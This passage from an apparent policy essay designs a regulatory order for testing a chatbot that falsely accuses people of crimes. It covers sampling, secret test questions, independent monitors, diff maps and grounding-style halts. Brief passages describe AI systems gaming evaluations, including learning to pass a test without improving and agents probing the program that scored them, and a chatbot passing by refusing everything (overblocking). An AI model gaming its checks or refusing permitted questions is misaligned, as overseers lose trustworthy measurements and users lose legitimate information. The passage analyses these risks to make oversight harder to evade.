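The 1% limit is only an illustration. A real authority would first measure the chatbot and its competitors to find out what a diligent developer can achieve. A stricter limit needs a larger test, since showing that the rate is under 0.1% takes at least 2,995 clean answers.

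No such limit protects every individual. If people ask the chatbot 100,000 questions a month about witnesses and victims, a rate just under 1% still means nearly 1,000 false accusations. So the order also gives the company 72 hours to block a false allegation after a complaint. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is a precedent for such a short deadline. It gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid request from the person shown.

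### Which questions should the tester ask?

A large sample is of little use if it contains the wrong questions. Suppose the chatbot makes false allegations in 0.1% of answers about people the press has never mentioned in connection with a crime, but in 8% of answers about witnesses and victims. If witnesses and victims make up 1% of the people tested, a test with random names would find a rate of about 0.18%. The chatbot would seem well within the limit, although it falsely accuses people like Morell far more often than the limit allows.

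The sample order therefore takes its names from press reports of trials. These reports also show what each person did at the trial, so the tester doesn't have to investigate all 773 people. If the chatbot accuses somebody of an unrelated crime, the tester can look for a source that supports the claim. People who share a name with a convicted criminal face a different risk and would need a separate test, since combining the two groups could hide a high rate in one.

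The wording of the test questions also affects the result. "Who is Ida Morell?" is neutral, while "What did Ida Morell go to prison for?" is leading because it implies she was convicted. Suppose the chatbot makes a false allegation in 0.2% of answers to neutral questions and 5% of answers to leading ones. If 10% of the test questions are leading, the overall rate is 0.68%, which is under the limit. If 30% are leading, the rate is 1.64%, which is over it. The authority should set the proportions before anyone sees a result, preferably using the company's records of how people ask about others, with personal details removed.

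The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A tester might ask ten questions about each of 30 people and count 300 trials. But if the chatbot is either always right or always wrong about a given person, those 300 answers contain no more information than 30. A chatbot that falsely accuses 1% of people would then pass with no failures 74% of the time. To avoid this, the tester should ask one question per person and choose only one person from each trial.

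If the company knew which names would be tested, it might correct only those 773 answers. The chatbot might also learn to pass the test without becoming more accurate. Perez notes that investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found that the actions of OpenAI's agents seemed aimed mainly at understanding the program that scored them. The tester should therefore keep the questions secret, choose new names for each round and use ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise. The method and the results can still be public.

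Even if the test is secret, a company can concentrate on the one thing the authority measures. False allegations of crime might fall while false claims about illness or bankruptcy rise, much as Meta met its housing targets while its ads reached fewer people. A few questions on subjects for which the order sets no limit would at least reveal the problem.

The easiest way for a chatbot to pass, however, is to say nothing about anybody. The control questions are meant to detect this overblocking. They cover true information that the public has good reason to want, such as whether a court convicted Morell's employer. A chatbot that refused every question about a trial would make no false allegations but would fail the control questions.

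European law already accepts some loss of information to protect a person's name. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name even if the linked pages are lawful. Perez points out that this leaves the search company to weigh privacy against the public interest. With control questions, the authority would take back part of that judgement by deciding what kinds of information the chatbot must continue to provide.

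### Who tests, and what do they need to see?

The Knight-Georgetown Institute reviewed nearly 100 remedies, including privacy settlements, tobacco cases and police reform orders, to develop its framework for social media and chatbot cases. It recommends a standing monitor who can inspect internal records, interview employees and supervise audits. The auditors should have technical expertise and no financial reason to certify compliance, and should schedule their audits around the company's product releases.

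The company should pay for outside measurement but not control it, so in the sample order the authority chooses the tester. Meta, by contrast, proposed the reviewer of its own housing advertisements. In a recent European precedent for outside supervision, AliExpress's June 2025 commitments under the Digital Services Act set up a monitoring trustee, according to *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026). However, the Knight-Georgetown Institute acknowledges that monitors in police reform cases have had uneven results and that it is unclear whether the benefits justified the cost.

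The main test would not expose a company's trade secrets because the tester only needs the chatbot's answers, which any user can obtain. The monitor can examine more sensitive records in confidence, while the public sees the method and the number of failures.

Ordinary accounts also make it harder for the company to give the tester a stricter version than the public gets. They don't help with an unreleased model, because the tester would have to trust that the model it received early is the one the company later releases, or verify this remotely. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes verification without direct access as an open problem. The sample order therefore requires another test after release.

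The records clause requires measurement, so companies can't avoid researching the harms of their own products. Plaintiffs have used such research as evidence against companies, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that companies are cutting it back as a result. The institute also wants companies to keep the tests behind their safety claims and, where relevant, their reasons for rejecting safer designs. Its working draft, *Litigating Platform Design* (2025), lists precedents, including the order that requires Workado to keep the tests behind any future claims about its AI detector.

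Cohen and colleagues propose a more ambitious record, a *diff map*, which would document how a company's policies become code. The name comes from a program that lists the differences between two files. Suppose the developer's managers decide that the chatbot must not accuse people of crimes without a source. The map would show which teams worked on the rule, how they interpreted "accuse" and "source", and whether they changed the training, the filter or both. The company would update the map whenever its internal operations changed, and an agency could treat an incomplete or inaccurate map as a violation in itself.

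Diff maps would be most useful when a harmful feature results from a decision, such as setting a target for longer conversations. They would reveal less about hallucinations, such as the claim that Morell was a fraudster, because nobody chose to produce them. Cohen and colleagues want the maps to cover unintended behaviour as well, but engineers can document only the causes they understand. Cohen and colleagues also accept that some companies would treat the maps as a box-ticking exercise. An authority would still need the test to establish whether a chatbot had failed, but the maps could help it find out why.

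All this costs money, which is a particular problem for small firms. Marino and Lane cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost and, for some types of system, could cost up to €400,000. Those figures cover a whole statute, so an order about one kind of error should cost much less. Cohen and colleagues would exempt the smallest firms from diff maps. An authority could also test small firms' systems itself, using questions it had already prepared for larger firms.

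A looser limit for small firms would be harder to justify, because Morell can lose a job over a false accusation no matter who made the chatbot. Even a firm like ScaleUp could meet the limit by filtering other developers' models or dropping one that fails.

### Testing after each update

Passing a check is weak evidence that a model the company releases a month later would also pass. Marino and Lane argue that manual checks of AI systems are too slow, because the system is likely to have changed by the time they are finished. They propose two automated programs. An "inspector" would continually check the system against the law, and a "mechanic" would repair any faults, for example by further training or unlearning, before the inspector checked again.

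This is a blueprint for research, and its testing half is more realistic than its repair half. Developers can already run automated tests before a release. Automatic repair would depend partly on unlearning, which often hides information without removing it. A repair might also damage something that the tests don't cover.

An automated grader may pass answers it should fail. If a language model grades the answers and misses one false allegation in five, a chatbot that actually makes false allegations in 1% of its answers would pass the 773-question test about 13% of the time, instead of 5%. Marino and Lane consider such false passes especially serious, because nobody repairs a fault that the inspector has missed. People should therefore also grade a random sample of the answers, including some that the model has marked as clean.

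The sample order combines the two approaches. The company can use automated tests for the small changes it makes every day and report the results to the monitor. The independent tester examines new models and major changes, and tests again every three months in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

### Stopping, repairing and returning

If the chatbot fails to meet its limit, the order needs a consequence that doesn't depend on another year of negotiation. Perez uses aircraft groundings as a model, which proceed through detection, halt, investigation, fix, validation and conditional return.

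The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the model's second fatal crash and without waiting for a finding on the cause. The problem turned out to involve flight control software and its interaction with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. In 2013, it had grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents and let airlines resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. Neither grounding order set a date for the aircraft's return or required the accident investigation to finish first.

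This sequence lets an authority stop a product on preliminary evidence but require stronger evidence before allowing it back. Under the sample order, the product must pass a test before it returns. The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models had no published condition for their return.

The comparison is limited because an inspector can check that a mechanic has installed an approved battery system, but no approved part can stop a chatbot from making false allegations. Validation therefore has to rely on checking the chatbot's answers, which is another reason to design the test carefully.

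The halt should also be limited to the kind of behaviour that went wrong. The court that blocked the 2010 drilling ban called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulted the government for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. Taking a whole chatbot offline because of its answers about witnesses would invite the same criticism. The sample fallback blocks only answers to questions about named private individuals. Many of those answers will be harmless, so the fallback works better as a temporary measure than a permanent one.

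Stopping an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, can be dangerous. Perez describes a 2013 accident in Quebec in which firefighters shut down a parked oil train's locomotive after it caught fire. This left no running locomotive to supply the air brakes, and the train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died. Regulators then made rules for securing stopped trains. An order to halt an agent that makes payments or controls machinery should likewise specify how to leave its unfinished tasks.

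### Who chooses the repair?

An authority that prescribes a specific repair may keep a developer from improving its design. If the order required a filter on Morell's name, the developer would have to keep that filter even after finding a better solution. Officials could also choose the wrong repair. Contributors to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's framework couldn't agree on whether remedies should remove end-to-end encryption from messages. Removing it might make some abuse easier to detect but would reduce everyone's privacy.

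Cohen and colleagues would let the company make the first proposal. They want Congress to give every agency that oversees information technology companies an explicit power to require redesign, modelled on product recalls. Under US consumer product law, a manufacturer can propose to repair or replace a defective product or refund its price. The agency can reject the plan and, if the company doesn't produce an acceptable one, take the product off the market. The proposed power would extend to every layer of a digital product. An agency could require a company to remove a manipulative feature from the interface, keep sensitive data from a merger in a separate dataset, or change or delete an algorithm.

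A redesign power largely resolves the worry about freezing a design, since the company can choose its repair and later propose a better one. But it gives the agency no standard for deciding which plans to accept, and the Autopilot recall showed that a company can complete a plan without showing much about its effect. The power would therefore work best with a numerical limit and a test like those in the sample order.

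Most agencies would also need technical help to judge a plan. Cohen and colleagues propose a Digital Redesign Bureau, staffed by experts in designing large consumer products. It would help investigators request the right documents, tell negotiators which changes are feasible, and examine the company's proposals. The bureau would have no enforcement power. For an order about false allegations, it would need statisticians as well as designers.

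These ideas come from a preliminary concept paper of July 2026 and would require new legislation. An authority with a power like Article 58(2)(d) could try the same procedure sooner by asking the company for a plan and then writing the promised result into its order.

Supervision should end when the company has shown that the repair lasts. For Meta's housing advertisements, it ended on a fixed date instead. The sample order ends after eight quarterly passes that cover at least two new models, so a company that repairs the fault early can leave supervision after about two years, while one that keeps failing stays under the order.

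### Harms that build up over months

A 773-question test can detect false allegations because each allegation appears in a single answer, but it would not detect a companion chatbot making a lonely user more isolated over a year, since every answer might look harmless on its own.

For harms of this kind, the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends *universal holdout experiments*, in which the company exempts a group of users from its design changes for at least twelve months and compares them with everyone else. Independent researchers would also survey users repeatedly, without depending on the company for data. A holdout can show whether new features make people worse off, but it is less suitable for testing a repair because the exempt group would have to keep using the harmful version.

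Where the evidence against a feature is already good, the institute prefers to ban it or switch it off by default. It suggests, for instance, that minors should get a chatbot without humanlike features by default. It would also forbid companies from tying staff pay to measures that undermine the remedy. Settlements with opioid manufacturers ended pay linked to sales volume, and a court could likewise end bonuses for longer conversations.

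In preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission said that TikTok "needs to change the basic design of its service" to protect users' wellbeing. Chapman, who co-wrote the institute's framework, argues that the Commission now has to specify how to measure and monitor such changes. The institute admits that measurement duties are harder to implement than simple bans, and considers them better suited to public authorities than to private lawsuits.

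### When is disclosure enough?

Disclosure is enough if the violation is a lack of information and the people at risk receive that information and can act on it. ScaleUp's confusing account of its subscription plans was such a case. The Pieces case in Texas came close, but the patients at risk did not receive the error rates.

More notices are not always better. The Knight-Georgetown Institute leaves out remedies that rely mainly on users' consent because people who see frequent consent requests stop considering them properly. Users may ignore a permanent warning for the same reason.

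If the product can injure someone who never sees the notice, the order should pair disclosure with a technical remedy. A warning can reduce the harm done during the 90 days before the first test and the harm from errors that remain afterwards. The test results would also allow a more informative warning than "AI can make mistakes". When somebody asks about a private individual, the chatbot could display, for example, "In the latest independent test, 2 of 773 answers about people in trial reports falsely accused them of a crime", with a link to the sources for its answer.

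An employer who reads that line has a reason to look up the trial before rejecting Morell. But Morell can't make an employer read it, so the company would still have to meet the limit and block the false statement when she reports it.
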